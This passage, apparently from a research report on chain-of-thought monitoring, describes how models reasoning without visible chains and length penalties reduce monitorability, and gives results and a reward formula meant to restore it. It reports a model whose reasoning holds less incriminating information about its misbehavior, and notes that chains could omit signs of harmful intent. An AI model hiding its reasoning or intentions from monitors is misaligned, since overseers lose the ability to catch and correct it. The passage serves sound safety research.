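Wang and colleagues also measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. This ability improved as base models got better at predicting text, and with some architectural changes. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

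There are signs that chains of thought are becoming harder to monitor in deployed models as well. The GPT-6 Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of earlier models.

Monitorability can also change when chain length hardly does. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that run their internal layers several times before writing each token. When the researchers doubled the passes from four to eight, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in chain length. Length stayed fairly stable on most tasks, so this was a weak test of its effect, but it does show that token count is an incomplete guide to monitorability.

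### Whether length penalties remove useful reasoning

A length penalty rewards a model for leaving things out, even things a monitor would need. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that training a chain of thought directly to meet some criterion might make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches decisions. Brevity is one such criterion, but their warning was a conjecture and they did not measure the effect.

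In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. A judge model then rated each chain from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a chain rated 4 and 1 scores 2.

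| Test | Before training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The score fell on all three tests as training went on, but the chains remained mostly complete and readable. This evidence comes from one model and one judge, and the score measures whether the reasoning explains an answer, not whether a monitor catches misbehavior. A chain could omit some arithmetic but still show every sign of a harmful intention, or omit those signs while keeping all the arithmetic.

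Anwar and colleagues then tried to restore the lost information without restoring all the length. They gave the model a further reward based on how much a chain of thought helps to predict the output that follows it. For a question x, a chain z and an output o of |o| tokens, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\,\log\frac{\pi(o\mid x,z)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o\mid x,z_k)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the output, and $z_1$ to $z_n$ are all the chains it wrote for that question, including z. Suppose a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero. Repeating a check therefore earns nothing unless it makes the output more predictable.

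On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro, it recovered 42% and kept 82%. These favorable tradeoffs suggest that much of the loss came from *what* the model had cut rather than how much. On AIME, however, it recovered 24% and kept 73%, about what one would expect from partly undoing the compression.

So a length penalty can make reasoning less informative, at least in this model. The studies of frontier models don't show that length penalties caused the decline in those models. Wang and colleagues link unwritten reasoning to better base models and to architecture, which would have an effect even if no developer penalized length. To separate these causes, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with a length penalty and one without, and compare how often the same monitor catches each misbehaving.

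Penalizing only the text after the answer, as dynamic rollout editing does, should preserve more of the explanation than penalizing the whole chain. It would be riskier for an agent, because an agent can work out how to carry out a plan before it questions whether it is allowed to, and the penalty could discourage that questioning.
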